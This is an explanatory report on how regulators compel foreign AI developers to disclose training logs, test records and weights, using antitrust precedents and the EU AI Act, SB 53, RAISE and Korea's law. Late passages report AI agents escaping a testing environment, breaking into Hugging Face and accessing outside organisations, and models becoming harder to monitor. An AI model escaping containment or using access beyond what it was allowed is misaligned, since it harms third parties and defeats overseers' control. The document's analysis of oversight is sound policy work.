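# Obtaining evidence from AI developers abroad: what antitrust enforcement shows about compelled disclosure of training logs, evaluation records and model weights

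## Why a regulator can make rules for foreign developers but not search their offices

AI safety regulation requires the developers of powerful AI models to assess and limit the harm their models could do. The developer holds nearly all the evidence needed to enforce these rules, including its training logs, its safety test results and the model itself. When the developer is in another country, a regulator can be fully entitled to apply its rules but have no way of getting the records that would prove a breach. Competition authorities, which police price-fixing and abuses of market power (antitrust, in American usage), have faced this problem for decades because international cartels also meet and keep their papers abroad.

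AI regulators have a much shorter enforcement record than antitrust authorities. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose AI models, began enforcing the EU's AI Act only on 2 August 2026 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). For now, most claims about how to compel evidence from a foreign developer are based on analogy with antitrust.

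### Making law, judging and enforcing

International lawyers divide a state's power over people and companies into three kinds because different rules govern each. *The Restatement and the Law of Jurisdiction* (Ryngaert, 2021) gives the definitions that the American Law Institute, a body of US judges, lawyers and scholars, uses in its summary of foreign relations law. Jurisdiction to prescribe is the authority to make law for persons, property or conduct, jurisdiction to adjudicate is the authority to apply that law, usually through courts or tribunals, and jurisdiction to enforce is the authority to compel people to comply.

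A state may regulate what happens abroad if it has what the Institute calls a "genuine connection" to the matter, but its enforcement jurisdiction normally stops at its border. Its officials may not search an office, seize a server or force a witness to talk in another state unless that state consents or a treaty or custom allows it.

A cartel example shows the difference between making rules for foreign companies and searching their offices. The *Antitrust Guidelines for International Enforcement and Cooperation* (2017), issued by the U.S. Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission, describe two companies with factories in "Country Alpha" that agree to raise the price of a widget they both sell around the world. American buyers pay the higher price. US law forbids the agreement, even though the companies never singled out the United States and American sales were a small part of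 the total. Suppose we add to this example that the only record of the agreement is the minutes of a meeting, kept at a head office in Alpha. The United States may still outlaw the agreement, and an American court with jurisdiction over the companies may try the case, but American officials may not enter the office to search for the minutes.

From October 2001 to January 2006, representatives of six leading makers of liquid crystal displays met in Taiwan to set prices for the panels used in monitors and laptops. Judge McKeown (2014), writing for a US appeals court in *United States v. Hsiung*, recounted that the companies wrote reports with price targets after each of these "Crystal Meetings". The Taiwanese company AU Optronics sent the reports to its American subsidiary, which used them to negotiate with Dell, HP and Apple. The conspiracy ended when the FBI raided the subsidiary's offices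 in Houston. The appeals court upheld the convictions of both companies and two executives, along with a $500 million fine on AU Optronics.

An information order is a regulator's binding demand for documents or answers, backed by a penalty. It is hard to classify as either making law or enforcing it, because the regulator sends nobody abroad but makes the company retrieve documents held there. The order could be seen as a state applying its own law at home or as a state exercising power on another's territory. The President of the General Court of the European Union leaned towards the first view in *Nuctech Warsaw Company Limited and Nuctech Netherlands v Commission* (2024), an interim order about emails on Chinese servers, but companies and foreign governments continue to argue for the second.

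### Effects at home

The United States can punish price-fixing agreed in Taiwan under the effects doctrine, which lets a state apply its law to conduct abroad that has substantial and foreseeable effects at home. The American Law Institute says, in a passage reproduced in *Territorial Principle* from the open casebook H2O, that international law recognises a state's power to make law for conduct with "a substantial effect within its territory". American antitrust law covers imports outright, but since 1982 it has covered other foreign trade only where the conduct has a "direct, substantial, and reasonably foreseeable effect" on American commerce. The display makers relied on that limit, since they had sold most of their panels to third parties around the world. McKeown answered in the first opinion that they had also sold plenty directly into the United States. The later version, *United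 States v. Hui Hsiung*, held that the effects on domestic commerce would support the verdict too.

European courts accepted the doctrine more slowly. They had asked whether a company *implemented* its agreement in Europe, and the American chipmaker Intel argued that this was the only permissible test. The case concerned Intel's deals with the Chinese company Lenovo over processors for delivery in China. In its *Judgment of the Court* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled against Intel. It held that EU law applies when conduct will foreseeably have an immediate and substantial effect in the EU, and that probable effects are enough to meet the foreseeability requirement. Intel also argued that the deals involved few computers, but the court assessed them as part of a wider strategy to keep notebooks with a rival's processors off the market, including in Europe. Otherwise,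 a company could avoid EU law by dividing a worldwide campaign into parts that were each too small or too distant for the law to apply.

A group of airlines tried again over an air freight cartel, for which the Commission had imposed fines of €776 million in 2017. According to the law firm Macfarlanes in *Final boarding call*, they argued that the Commission had to show implementation as well as effects because almost all sales of freight services into Europe took place outside Europe. The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected this argument in February 2026. Its press release, *Airfreight cartel* (2026), confirms that the two tests are alternatives, so effects alone suffice. Courthouse News reported that the judges looked to the knock-on effects inside Europe of more expensive air transport.

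One objection to the effects doctrine is that it lets two states regulate the same conduct when both have a connection to it. Some American courts have therefore weighed foreign interests before applying US antitrust law. Ryngaert finds too little state practice to establish such weighing as a rule of customary international law, though he thinks broader principles, such as proportionality and non-intervention, may still require restraint.

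Making rules for foreign developers is probably easier for an AI regulator than searching their offices. A developer that sells access to its model to people in Europe is doing business there, so the regulator may not need the effects doctrine. If it does, perhaps because a foreign company has put a model online for anyone to download, the Intel and air freight judgments offer considerable support for applying its rules. However, both are antitrust judgments, and applying them to AI safety is an extrapolation.

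### The records a safety regulator would want

In an AI case, model artefacts take the place of meeting minutes as evidence. These are the records and files that a developer produces in making a model. They include code and configuration files, but the most important are training logs, evaluation records and model weights.

Training logs are the running record that software keeps while a model learns. They typically show how far training has got, how large the model's errors still are, how many chips are working and how fast, and when a run crashed and restarted. A regulator would want them mainly to prove how much computation went into the model, because some duties begin at a threshold. The EU AI Act as adopted in 2024, for instance, presumes "systemic risk" above 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The total is the number of chips multiplied by their peak speed, the fraction of that speed they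 actually reach, and the running time. Ten thousand chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second and running at 40 per cent of that, perform 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second in total and cross the threshold after about 29 days. Outsiders may know roughly how many chips a company owns, but the log shows how long those chips worked on this particular model. A cruder method counts about six operations for each of the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) per token, or word fragment, of training text, but the amount of text is another figure that usually comes from the developer.

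Evaluation records document the tests a developer ran on its model, including the tasks, the model's full answers, the scores and the conditions. The most relevant records here come from dangerous-capability tests, which check, for example, whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network. The conditions matter as much as the scores, because a model that fails a hacking task on its only attempt, with no software tools, may succeed with tools and fifty attempts. A published summary could mention only the failure. With the full records, a regulator could establish what the developer knew and when, including whether it ran a test at all and whether a worrying result arrived before or after the release date.

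Weights are a model's final parameters, and in practice they are the model. They are stored in files that anyone with suitable hardware and software can run. At two bytes each, 400 billion weights take up 800 gigabytes. A regulator that had the weights could repeat the developer's tests or devise its own. It could also check whether the deployed model is the one that was tested. Developers often adjust a model after testing it, so reassuring test results may describe a version that no customer ever used. Comparing the tested and deployed files shows whether they are identical, but if they differ, someone still has to work out whether the difference matters.

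### Administrative, criminal and civil proceedings

The available ways of obtaining evidence depend on the kind of case. In administrative proceedings, the same authority investigates, decides whether there was a breach and sets any fine, subject to review by the courts. The Commission dealt with the airlines this way, and the AI Office also enforces the AI Act through administrative proceedings. The main tools in such proceedings are information orders and, where the law provides for them, inspections of business premises.

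Criminal proceedings carry heavier penalties and give the state stronger powers to gather evidence. Under the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, individuals face up to ten years in prison and companies face fines of up to $100 million, or more where the gains or losses were large. Prosecutors can use a grand jury to compel documents and testimony. They can also use mutual legal assistance treaties (MLATs), under which one state gathers evidence for another. These treaties usually serve criminal cases. The U.S. Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission describe the treaty with Germany as unique among American MLATs because it also provides for American help in Germany's administrative cartel cases. An AI regulator with purely administrative powers would therefore usually be unable to use MLATs, which American cartel prosecutors often rely on.

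In private civil proceedings, those who suffered the harm sue, and in American antitrust cases they can recover three times their loss. They depend on a court to order the other side to disclose documents. For evidence abroad, the court can send a letter rogatory, a formal request to a foreign court to take testimony or serve papers. The OECD's *International Cooperation in Competition Law Enforcement* describes this method as time-consuming and cumbersome.

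### Where the developer stands

An offshore developer is one whose staff, servers and records are outside the territory of the regulator whose rules apply to its model. For European regulators, this includes American companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic and Chinese ones such as DeepSeek. These companies may open sales or policy offices in Europe, but most of their work and records are elsewhere. The same territorial limits on a regulator's powers apply whether a company is based in an allied or a rival country, though help may be easier to get from an ally.

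What the regulator can do then depends largely on what the developer has inside the border. Some developers have a local subsidiary, as AU Optronics did in Houston, which gives the regulator premises to inspect, employees to question and assets from which to collect a fine. But the subsidiary may not hold the evidence. The Crystal Meeting reports reached the American subsidiary because its staff needed them to quote prices, whereas staff who sell chatbot subscriptions have no obvious use for a training log.

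Other developers have only an authorised representative in the EU, a person or firm that a non-EU model provider must appoint to hold its documentation and deal with regulators. The regulator can write to the representative and obtain the documents the representative must keep, but it is unlikely to find engineers, servers or much money there.

The last position is that of a developer with no local presence whose weights anyone can download. The regulator already has access to the weights, which are the hardest evidence to obtain from other developers, so it can run the model and measure its dangerous capabilities directly. But it cannot learn from the weights what the developer's own tests showed before release, and the model's size is only part of what it needs to calculate the computation used in training. It also has no tested version to compare with the deployed model. The developer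 has nobody within the regulator's territory to receive an information order.

### Why antitrust, and where it misleads

Antitrust has a longer record than any other field of regulators seeking documents that foreign companies would rather keep. The record is also broad, since more than 130 jurisdictions had antitrust laws by 2017. The European Commission's competition cases are administrative, which makes them a closer guide for the AI Office than the American cases. The more impressive-looking American results were partly due to an FBI raid and the prospect of prison, so a regulator that can only impose fines cannot assume it will get the same results.

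The United States treats cartels as a crime, but the OECD notes that relatively few jurisdictions do. This limits the use of mutual legal assistance treaties (MLATs), and it limits extradition still further because extradition requires the conduct to be a crime in both countries.

The larger difference is that many states ban price-fixing, while few have binding AI safety rules. When a competition authority asks a foreign counterpart for help with a price-fixing case, the conduct is usually illegal in the counterpart's country too and may be hurting consumers there. A government asked for a developer's evaluation records may have no equivalent law, no agency with the power to collect them and, if the developer is a national champion, little interest in helping. Even with shared rules, antitrust cooperation is not easy. The ICN, a network of competition authorities, and the OECD (2021) report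 that cooperation has increased across all areas of enforcement but that long-standing legal barriers remain.

An AI regulator has one advantage over an antitrust authority. Cartels operate in secret, so an authority may not learn for years that there is any evidence to look for. A developer announces its model and offers it to the public, so the regulator knows from the first day which company to ask for evidence and which model to ask about.

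## What AI safety laws let a regulator demand

The EU AI Act covers any company, wherever it is based, that puts a general-purpose AI model on the European market. The Act calls such a company a "provider". A general-purpose model is one that can do many different tasks, like the models behind ChatGPT. The amendments the EU adopted in July 2026 keep the rule that location doesn't matter, as shown in the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

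On paper, an offshore developer must give the Commission the same evidence as a European one. Articles 91 to 93 contain the powers to demand it. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) counts these powers among the most far-reaching that any government has claimed over advanced AI.

### Documents, access and measures

Under Article 91 of the Act, the Commission may ask a provider for the documentation it already has to draw up and for any additional information needed to assess compliance, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 91 Power to Request Documentation and Information*.

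The compulsory documentation is mostly description. Annex XI of the Act requires the model's architecture and number of parameters, the training methods, the kinds of data, and the computation, time and energy that training took. If a model has systemic risk, the provider must add its evaluation strategy and results and describe any red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave). A regulator would therefore get the total computation and the test results, but not the training log and probably not the model's full answers.

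The Commission would have to use the clause on additional information to get the logs and the answers. The clause looks broad enough, since a training log is the obvious way to check a claimed total. But the information must be necessary for assessing compliance, so the Commission must connect each request to a duty in the Act. It must also state the request's legal basis and purpose.

Article 91 contains no rule about where the records are held. The provider has the duty to answer, so a log on a server in California or Hangzhou seems to be covered if the provider can retrieve it. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover under Article 101.

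According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office's first choice is to hold "technical compliance dialogues" with providers, and it keeps the formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough.

Article 92 lets the AI Office test the model to check compliance, but only when the information it obtained under Article 91 is insufficient. The office may also test the model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise it. The Commission can ask for access through an API (an interface that lets outside software send the model questions and collect its answers) or through other technical means, including source code. It can appoint outside experts to do the testing.

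If a developer withholds documents requested under Article 91, the AI Office is left with insufficient information, which gives it grounds to request access to the model. However, it then depends on the same developer to provide that access.

Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a provider to comply with its duties, to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. After AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic hacked outside organisations during testing in the summer of 2026, the Commission's spokesman Thomas Regnier publicly reminded providers of the recall power. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously raised a recall in connection with specific incidents.

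Article 93 matters for evidence because it means a developer can lose more than money. A company that earns revenue in Europe has good reason to hand over its records if the alternative is to leave the market. The threat is much weaker against a developer that has already released its weights, since nobody can recall the copies others have downloaded.

### What access to a model includes

The Act left the technical details of access to the Commission, which set them out in July 2026. Article 2 of the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lists API access, internal access, source code, model weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while using it. The list is not exhaustive, and the Commission may ask for "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider".

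Employee-level access is useful because staff can often run a model without the safeguards that the public version usually has. These safeguards include filters that block some questions and training that makes the model refuse others. A tester who can use only the public version may learn that the model refuses to help with a biological weapon without learning whether it could help.

The regulation also bars providers from imposing technical limits that materially impede an evaluation, and the Commission's decision can set a minimum speed and volume for the model's responses. For example, a connection that allows a few dozen attempts a day is of little use for a hacking test that needs thousands.

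The European Commission can require a provider to disable logging that would record what the Commission's testers do, to the extent needed to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality. A developer that could read the testers' questions would learn which dangers the Commission suspected, and could train the model to do well on those questions before the next round. But companies also use access logs to detect theft of their model weights, so disabling them could weaken security. Although the Commission requires its outside experts to maintain security protocols, the developer still has to trust them while it cannot monitor their activity.

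Article 2 covers access to the model but does not mention training logs or records of past tests. Employee-level access might include the internal tools where staff keep them, but Article 91 is the safer legal basis for requesting them. Article 2 also does not specify whether access to weights means a copy in Brussels or a supervised session on the developer's machines. The difference is large for an offshore developer, because a copy would take its most valuable file out of its home country.

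The Commission can use these powers before it opens formal proceedings. At that stage it can also keep a model off the market if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and an initial review of the evidence indicates an infringement. This lower standard of proof could help the Commission act against a developer that is slow to produce its records. The Commission has five years from the end of the conduct to impose a fine. Each request for information or access restarts that period, normally up to a total of ten years.

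### The representative in Europe

Under Article 54, a provider from outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative before it puts a model on the market. The AI Office can then write to the representative instead of the provider, or to both. Antitrust law has no equivalent, so a competition authority usually has to find a subsidiary or write to the head office.

The representative must check that the provider has drawn up the Annex XI documentation and met its other duties. It must keep a copy of the documentation for ten years after the model goes on the market and, on a reasoned request, give the AI Office the information needed to show compliance. So the regulator should always find some evidence within the EU, but the training log that could confirm the developer's figure for training computation would still be abroad.

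If the developer sends nothing, the representative has almost nothing to produce. Article 54 obliges the provider to enable the representative to do its job, but gives the representative no right to take what it needs from the provider's systems. A small firm that represents several foreign developers for a fee would probably have only the mandate, the developer's contact details and some correspondence.

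A representative that has reason to think the provider is breaching the Act must end the mandate and immediately tell the AI Office why. The explanation could be useful evidence, since a letter saying that the developer never supplied its test results would point to a breach even without the results. But the office would then have lost its contact in Europe. The representative also has little incentive to resign, because it would lose a paying client and Article 101 lets the Commission fine providers but not their representatives.

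Article 54 exempts developers from appointing a representative for models released under a free and open-source licence with public weights, architecture and usage information, unless the model has systemic risk. The exemption is hard to police because only the developer's records would prove whether a model crossed the computation threshold for systemic risk. A company that trained an open model just above the threshold and reported a figure just below it would avoid both the stricter duties and the need for a representative. However, the Commission can designate a model as having systemic risk on other grounds, including the number of parameters and performance on benchmarks, which anyone can measure once the weights are public.

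### Inspecting a developer's offices

Antitrust officials can inspect a company unannounced, which Articles 91 to 93 do not provide for. Article 20 of Regulation 1/2003, the EU's main law on antitrust procedure, lets the Commission enter a company's premises, examine and copy its records in any medium, seal rooms and ask staff for explanations on the spot. If the Commission orders the inspection by formal decision, the company must submit to it. If the company resists such an inspection, the national authorities must help the Commission, with the police if necessary.

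Instead, the Commission sends a model provider a letter with a deadline. Providers need that time to collect the records, but a dishonest provider can also use it to choose which ones to withhold. The articles on models also do not expressly empower the Commission to order a provider to preserve its records.

The AI Office's general task of monitoring providers, in Article 89, is weak support for a power to enter their buildings and inspect them. In a case that the chemical company Hoechst brought in the 1980s, the Court of Justice held that public authorities need a legal basis to intervene in a company's private activities.

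In July 2026 the EU added an inspection power to the Act, but only for AI systems, not models. A system is the product people use, such as ChatGPT, and the model is the component underneath it. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) introduced Article 75a, which lets the AI Office inspect a company that has built both the system and its model. The powers closely resemble those in Article 20. Officials may enter premises, examine and copy data, question staff and seal rooms. The office can also inspect remotely and order the company to retain documents. Officials may enter only premises "located in the Union", a restriction that Article 20 does not spell out.

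OpenAI makes both ChatGPT and the models it runs on, so the AI Office could search its European premises if it were enforcing the rules on AI systems. Few of those rules apply yet, mainly the bans on certain practices and some transparency duties, because the July amendments postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

It is unclear whether the office could use what it found in such a search to prove a breach of the rules on models. Article 75a allows it to use the information only for the purpose of the Act, which includes those rules. But the inspection must serve the office's tasks concerning systems, so officials could hardly set out to find a training log. The log is also unlikely to be in a European sales office.

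### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests, titled "Simple request for information", on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained its powers. The date comes from *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers in the EU.

In EU antitrust law, a company does not have to answer a "simple" request, though it risks a fine if it replies and misleads the Commission. The July amendments also distinguish simple requests from mandatory ones for AI systems. But Article 91 does not make this distinction for models, and Article 101 allows fines for failing to comply with a request. A developer that ignored the August letter could still argue that its title made a reply optional. The Commission could avoid this argument by giving its next letter a different title.

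The Commission sent requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). It did not name them. Regnier said the questions were mostly about safety and copyright (AFP in The Star, *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*). Providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions on their stricter duties. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, later said that developers of the most advanced models were asked about security (including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of), external evaluation, and the monitoring of how people use the models (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

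The best-known follow-up concerns the summer's hacking incidents. One of OpenAI's agents had escaped its testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, and an Anthropic model had gained access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. The office judged the documents insufficient and sent information requests in October, according to press reports that Constantin cites. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

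OpenAI and Anthropic both replied. On 6 December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quoted a Commission spokesperson as saying the Commission was still assessing the answers. Bloomberg's sources expected formal proceedings in December or January.

Two offshore developers answered within about two months, which is encouraging for the AI Office, but they were the easy cases. Both sell to European customers, had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, and had already disclosed the incidents themselves. Only the Commission and the companies know whether the replies included raw logs or just descriptions of them.

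There is no comparable information about Chinese developers. Some recipients were in Asia, but the public reports do not identify any Chinese recipient, reply or refusal, so it is unclear whether any Chinese developer gave the AI Office full answers.

The October requests have also started an argument about the Act's scope. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and both incidents happened during tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a testing environment. If it does not, a developer could refuse to hand over its records of the escape on the ground that they are not necessary for assessing compliance. The Commission could reasonably answer that Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and mitigate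 risks from a model's development as well as its use. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If a developer contests this, a court might have to decide what the Act covers before the AI Office sees the disputed logs.

The regulator also needs enough staff to read the answers. Christoph describes the unit that oversees models with systemic risk as small and cites a report by Pour Demain, a policy organisation, recommending at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The Commission said the entire AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, and their work also included research funding and industrial policy. The July amendments require the EU to give the office adequate resources but do not set a number. More than 30 sets of replies would be a heavy load for a small team even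 if every company cooperated, and checking them against raw logs would take far longer than reading them. In November several policy organisations wrote to EU leaders that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. Uuk reports that they asked the EU to build the capacity to verify these declarations, including claims about computation and test results.

### California, New York and South Korea

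The two main American state laws rely more on what developers publish than on what officials can demand. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on companies that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models with over 10²⁶ operations. These companies must publish a safety framework and, with each new model, a report summarising their risk assessments. They must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days.

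SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets from what they publish, but requires them to keep the unredacted information for five years. The law does little else to preserve evidence for investigators. It does not give officials a new power to demand training logs, full test records or weights, and it does not mention records held abroad. California's Attorney General, who enforces the law, would have to subpoena documents under existing general powers in state law, or sue and ask the court to order disclosure. This may be enough for companies based in San Francisco, but the Attorney General would face the same difficulty as an antitrust authority in getting evidence from a developer in China.

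The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have gone further. Large developers would have had to record their safety tests and results in enough detail for others to repeat the tests, and keep those records for five years after they stopped deploying the model. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December on the basis of agreed amendments, which replaced much of it with terms modelled on California's. The agreed version gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and sets up an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Neither version has a rule on evidence held abroad.

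South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, is closer to the European model. It applies to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or users in Korea, a version of the effects doctrine. Foreign AI companies above a certain size that have no address or office in Korea must appoint a domestic representative. The representative's tasks include submitting the results of the company's safety measures to the Ministry of Science and ICT. If the representative breaks these rules, the law treats the breach as the company's own. This gives the company a stronger reason to provide its representative with the necessary information than the EU's rule on resignation does.

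When the ministry suspects a breach, it can also order a company to submit relevant materials, a phrase that could cover logs and test records, and send officials into the company's offices to examine books and documents. This power of entry goes further than the EU's rules for models, which do not let the AI Office inspect a company. But the South Korean law does not address materials held abroad, and the maximum fine is only 30 million won, or roughly $20,000. Officials also cannot use the power of entry against companies that need a domestic representative, because only companies with no office in Korea need one.

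## Sending a binding order to a company abroad

Regulators exercise most of the powers in these AI laws by letter, and lawyers often conflate three separate questions about such a letter: whether the statute extends to companies abroad, whether the regulator can deliver the order in a way the law recognises (known as service), and whether it can punish a company that ignores the order. A regulator may have clear power to write to a company in Hangzhou, and an address to write to, but no way to punish the company for ignoring the letter.

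### The notices to BMW and Volkswagen

The main issue in a British case about scrap cars was whether a statute extends abroad. Section 26 of the Competition Act 1998 lets the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's competition regulator, require "any person" to produce documents for an investigation. When the case arose, the Act did not specify whether that person had to be in the UK. In March 2022 the CMA began investigating whether carmakers had colluded over the recycling of old cars and vans. It believed they had agreed important parts of the scheme abroad. The Court of Appeal's *Competition and Markets Authority v Volkswagen Aktiengesellschaft* (2024) describes how the CMA tried to get the records from Germany.

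On 1 April 2022 the CMA sent a notice to BMW's British subsidiary, its German parent BMW AG and every other company in the group, requesting the names of the people involved, notes of meetings, and the messages staff had sent before and after them. The subsidiary replied, but said it had no access to documents the parent held. In May the parent refused to respond further. It said it had legal advice that the CMA had no power over it, and that answering voluntarily might break German and EU data protection law. In December the CMA fined BMW AG £30,000, plus £15,000 for each day until it complied, the highest amounts the Act allowed.

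CMA inspectors visited Volkswagen's British subsidiary on the day the investigation opened. The subsidiary said the information the CMA wanted was not accessible from its premises. The CMA then sent a notice to the whole Volkswagen group, and the German parent asked the High Court to rule that the notice was unlawful.

The Competition Appeal Tribunal and the High Court ruled for the carmakers on both challenges in a single judgment in February 2023. English courts presume that Parliament legislates only for the UK unless something indicates otherwise, and the judges found it "very easy" to read such a limit into the words "any person". On the CMA's reading, one notice would bind every company in a worldwide group as long as one of them had a link to the UK, which the judges called "aggressively extraterritorial". They accepted that the ban on cartels covers some agreements made abroad, but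 thought this was weak evidence of how far the power to investigate reaches, because an investigation comes before any finding of a breach.

Under the judgment, the CMA could not compel production of the German files, because the parents did not have to answer and the British subsidiaries had to produce only what they held or legally controlled.

The Court of Appeal reversed this in January 2024. Both sides accepted that the ban on cartels applies to agreements made abroad if the companies carry them out in the UK or intend to, and that the CMA may investigate such agreements even when the companies are wholly offshore. Section 26 exists "for the purposes of an investigation". The judges therefore expected it to have the same reach as the investigation it serves, and found nothing in the Act to suggest otherwise.

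The judges also said that if the carmakers were right, there would be a "gaping lacuna" in the CMA's effectiveness, because conspirators could organise a cartel from abroad and be more or less immune from investigation. The carmakers objected that there was no evidence the CMA needed the power. The CMA's barrister told the court that it used the power "frequently", and the judges thought the need was obvious anyway. This is weak evidence, but the argument is probably stronger for AI, because an offshore developer's training logs are abroad from the start, while a cartel has to move its meetings and papers there.

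BMW's barrister argued that if a notice binds a whole group, a subsidiary in Japan could face a penalty without knowing about the investigation. The court considered this improbable and said that such a company might have a reasonable excuse, which the Act accepts as a defence.

The CMA also won a separate point about the British subsidiaries. The Act's definition of a "person" includes an "undertaking", which in competition law is a single economic unit that may contain many companies. The court concluded that a subsidiary receiving a notice must answer for the whole group. Lacking the legal power to make its parent hand over documents is no defence, because the group decides internally whether to comply.

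The CMA's barrister said that a dawn raid abroad was "out of the question" and acknowledged that punishing a foreign company for ignoring a notice could be difficult. The judges treated these limits as a normal part of a regulator's work and as irrelevant to whether Parliament had given the CMA the power to send a notice abroad.

The cartel case ended in April 2025, when the CMA fined ten carmakers, including BMW and Volkswagen, and two trade bodies a total of about £77.7 million after they settled and admitted taking part. But the fines are weak evidence that notices to foreign parent companies work, because Mercedes-Benz had reported the cartel and received immunity.

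### Why the Serious Fraud Office lost

Three years before the carmakers' appeal, the UK Supreme Court had reached the opposite conclusion about a similar power. The Serious Fraud Office (SFO), which prosecutes major fraud and bribery in the UK, was investigating the British subsidiary of KBR, an American engineering company. Peters & Peters' *Supreme Court blow for SFO on extraterritorial effect of section 2 notices* (2021) recounts that in July 2017 the SFO sent the American parent a notice requiring it to produce material held overseas. The High Court upheld the notice in 2018, but the Supreme Court unanimously reversed that ruling.

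The parent had British subsidiaries but no fixed place of business in the UK, according to the UK Supreme Court (2021). The SFO had served the notice on one of the parent's officers while she was in the country. WilmerHale's *UK Supreme Court Rules on Territorial Extent of SFO’s Powers* (2021) notes that the court found her presence irrelevant. Handing her the notice in the UK allowed the SFO to serve it but could not extend the statute's reach. After the ruling, the SFO still has power over companies that carry on business in the UK, and a British company must still produce documents it keeps abroad.

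The two cases came out differently partly because the penalties differ. Refusing an SFO notice is a criminal offence, as the UK Supreme Court's *R (on the application of KBR, Inc) v Director* (2021) explains, and courts are especially reluctant to assume that Parliament meant to make conduct abroad a crime. Ignoring a CMA notice leads only to a civil penalty. The carmakers pointed out that ignoring a notice had been a crime when Parliament passed the Competition Act, but the Court of Appeal looked at the law as it stood when the CMA sent its notices.

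The SFO could also have used the detailed system Parliament had built for requesting evidence from foreign governments in criminal cases, which limits how investigators may use the documents and sets rules for returning them. The Supreme Court found it improbable that Parliament had meant to let the SFO bypass that system by writing directly to the company. The CMA had no equivalent system. It had signed a memorandum in 2020 with the competition authorities of the United States, Australia, New Zealand and Canada, but this was not legislation, and the attached model agreement on investigative help had never led to an actual agreement.

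An AI safety law that puts duties on foreign developers and enforces information orders with civil fines looks more like the Competition Act than the statute in KBR. The lack of any treaty system for AI evidence, though a serious handicap in other ways, would help the regulator here, because a court could not say that the legislature had intended it to use treaties instead. A legislature that makes refusal a crime and does not say whether the power applies abroad risks the same result as in KBR. These points rest on English law, and courts elsewhere may treat a statute's silence differently.

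### What Parliament added in 2024

The bill that became the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 was already before Parliament when the Court of Appeal ruled. The Act gave the CMA an express power in the Competition Act to send an information notice to someone outside the UK if it is investigating that person's activities or if the person has a connection with the UK, for example by carrying on business there.

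This is narrower in one respect than the phrase "any person" as the Court of Appeal read it. A foreign bystander with no British connection is outside the power, however useful its records. In an AI case, the bystander might be a data centre company that rented out the chips for a training run and never had a British customer. Its billing records could show how long the run lasted.

The 2024 Act also changed the penalties. At £15,000 a day, ignoring the CMA for a year would have cost BMW about £5.5 million, a trivial sum for a company with annual revenue well over €100 billion. The CMA can now fine a business up to 1 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover for failing to comply, and up to 5 per cent of its daily turnover for each day the failure continues. For a company with annual turnover of £10 billion, the daily maximum is about £1.4 million.

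A higher maximum doesn't help if the regulator never imposes the fine on a foreign company, and the European Commission has been cautious about this. In 1997 it wrote in a guide to its procedures that it could send requests to firms outside the Community but could not impose sanctions if they failed to comply. By 2018 it had softened this and told the OECD that it had "so far refrained" from enforcing procedural fines on companies outside the European Economic Area. The Court of Appeal quoted both statements to show that a regulator can hold a broad power and use it with restraint. The same statements are less comforting for the Commission's AI Office, which may have to fine an American or Chinese developer that doesn't answer. The Commission's usual way round the problem in competition cases is to write to a subsidiary in Europe and ask it to answer for the whole group. (Collecting a fine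 from a company with no assets in Europe is a further problem.)

### Delivering the order

In 2008 the Anglo-Australian mining company BHP Billiton was trying to buy its rival Rio Tinto. Both sold iron ore to Japanese steelmakers, so the Japan Fair Trade Commission (JFTC) wanted to examine the bid. A US embassy cable from that September, in Scoop's *Cablegate* (2008), reported that the JFTC had ordered BHP to submit its plans and had assigned a team of eight to the case.

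BHP refused to accept the order. The JFTC then used service by publication, in which it posts a notice at its own offices saying that the document is ready for collection, and the law treats the document as delivered after a waiting period. BHP had until 17 November to hand over the details and faced possible legal action if it did not, according to MiningNews.Net's *Japan orders BHP to hand over Rio bid details*. After BHP refused, Japan also looked to the EU for help, according to Law360's *Japan To Ask EU To Block BHP-Rio Tinto Merger*.

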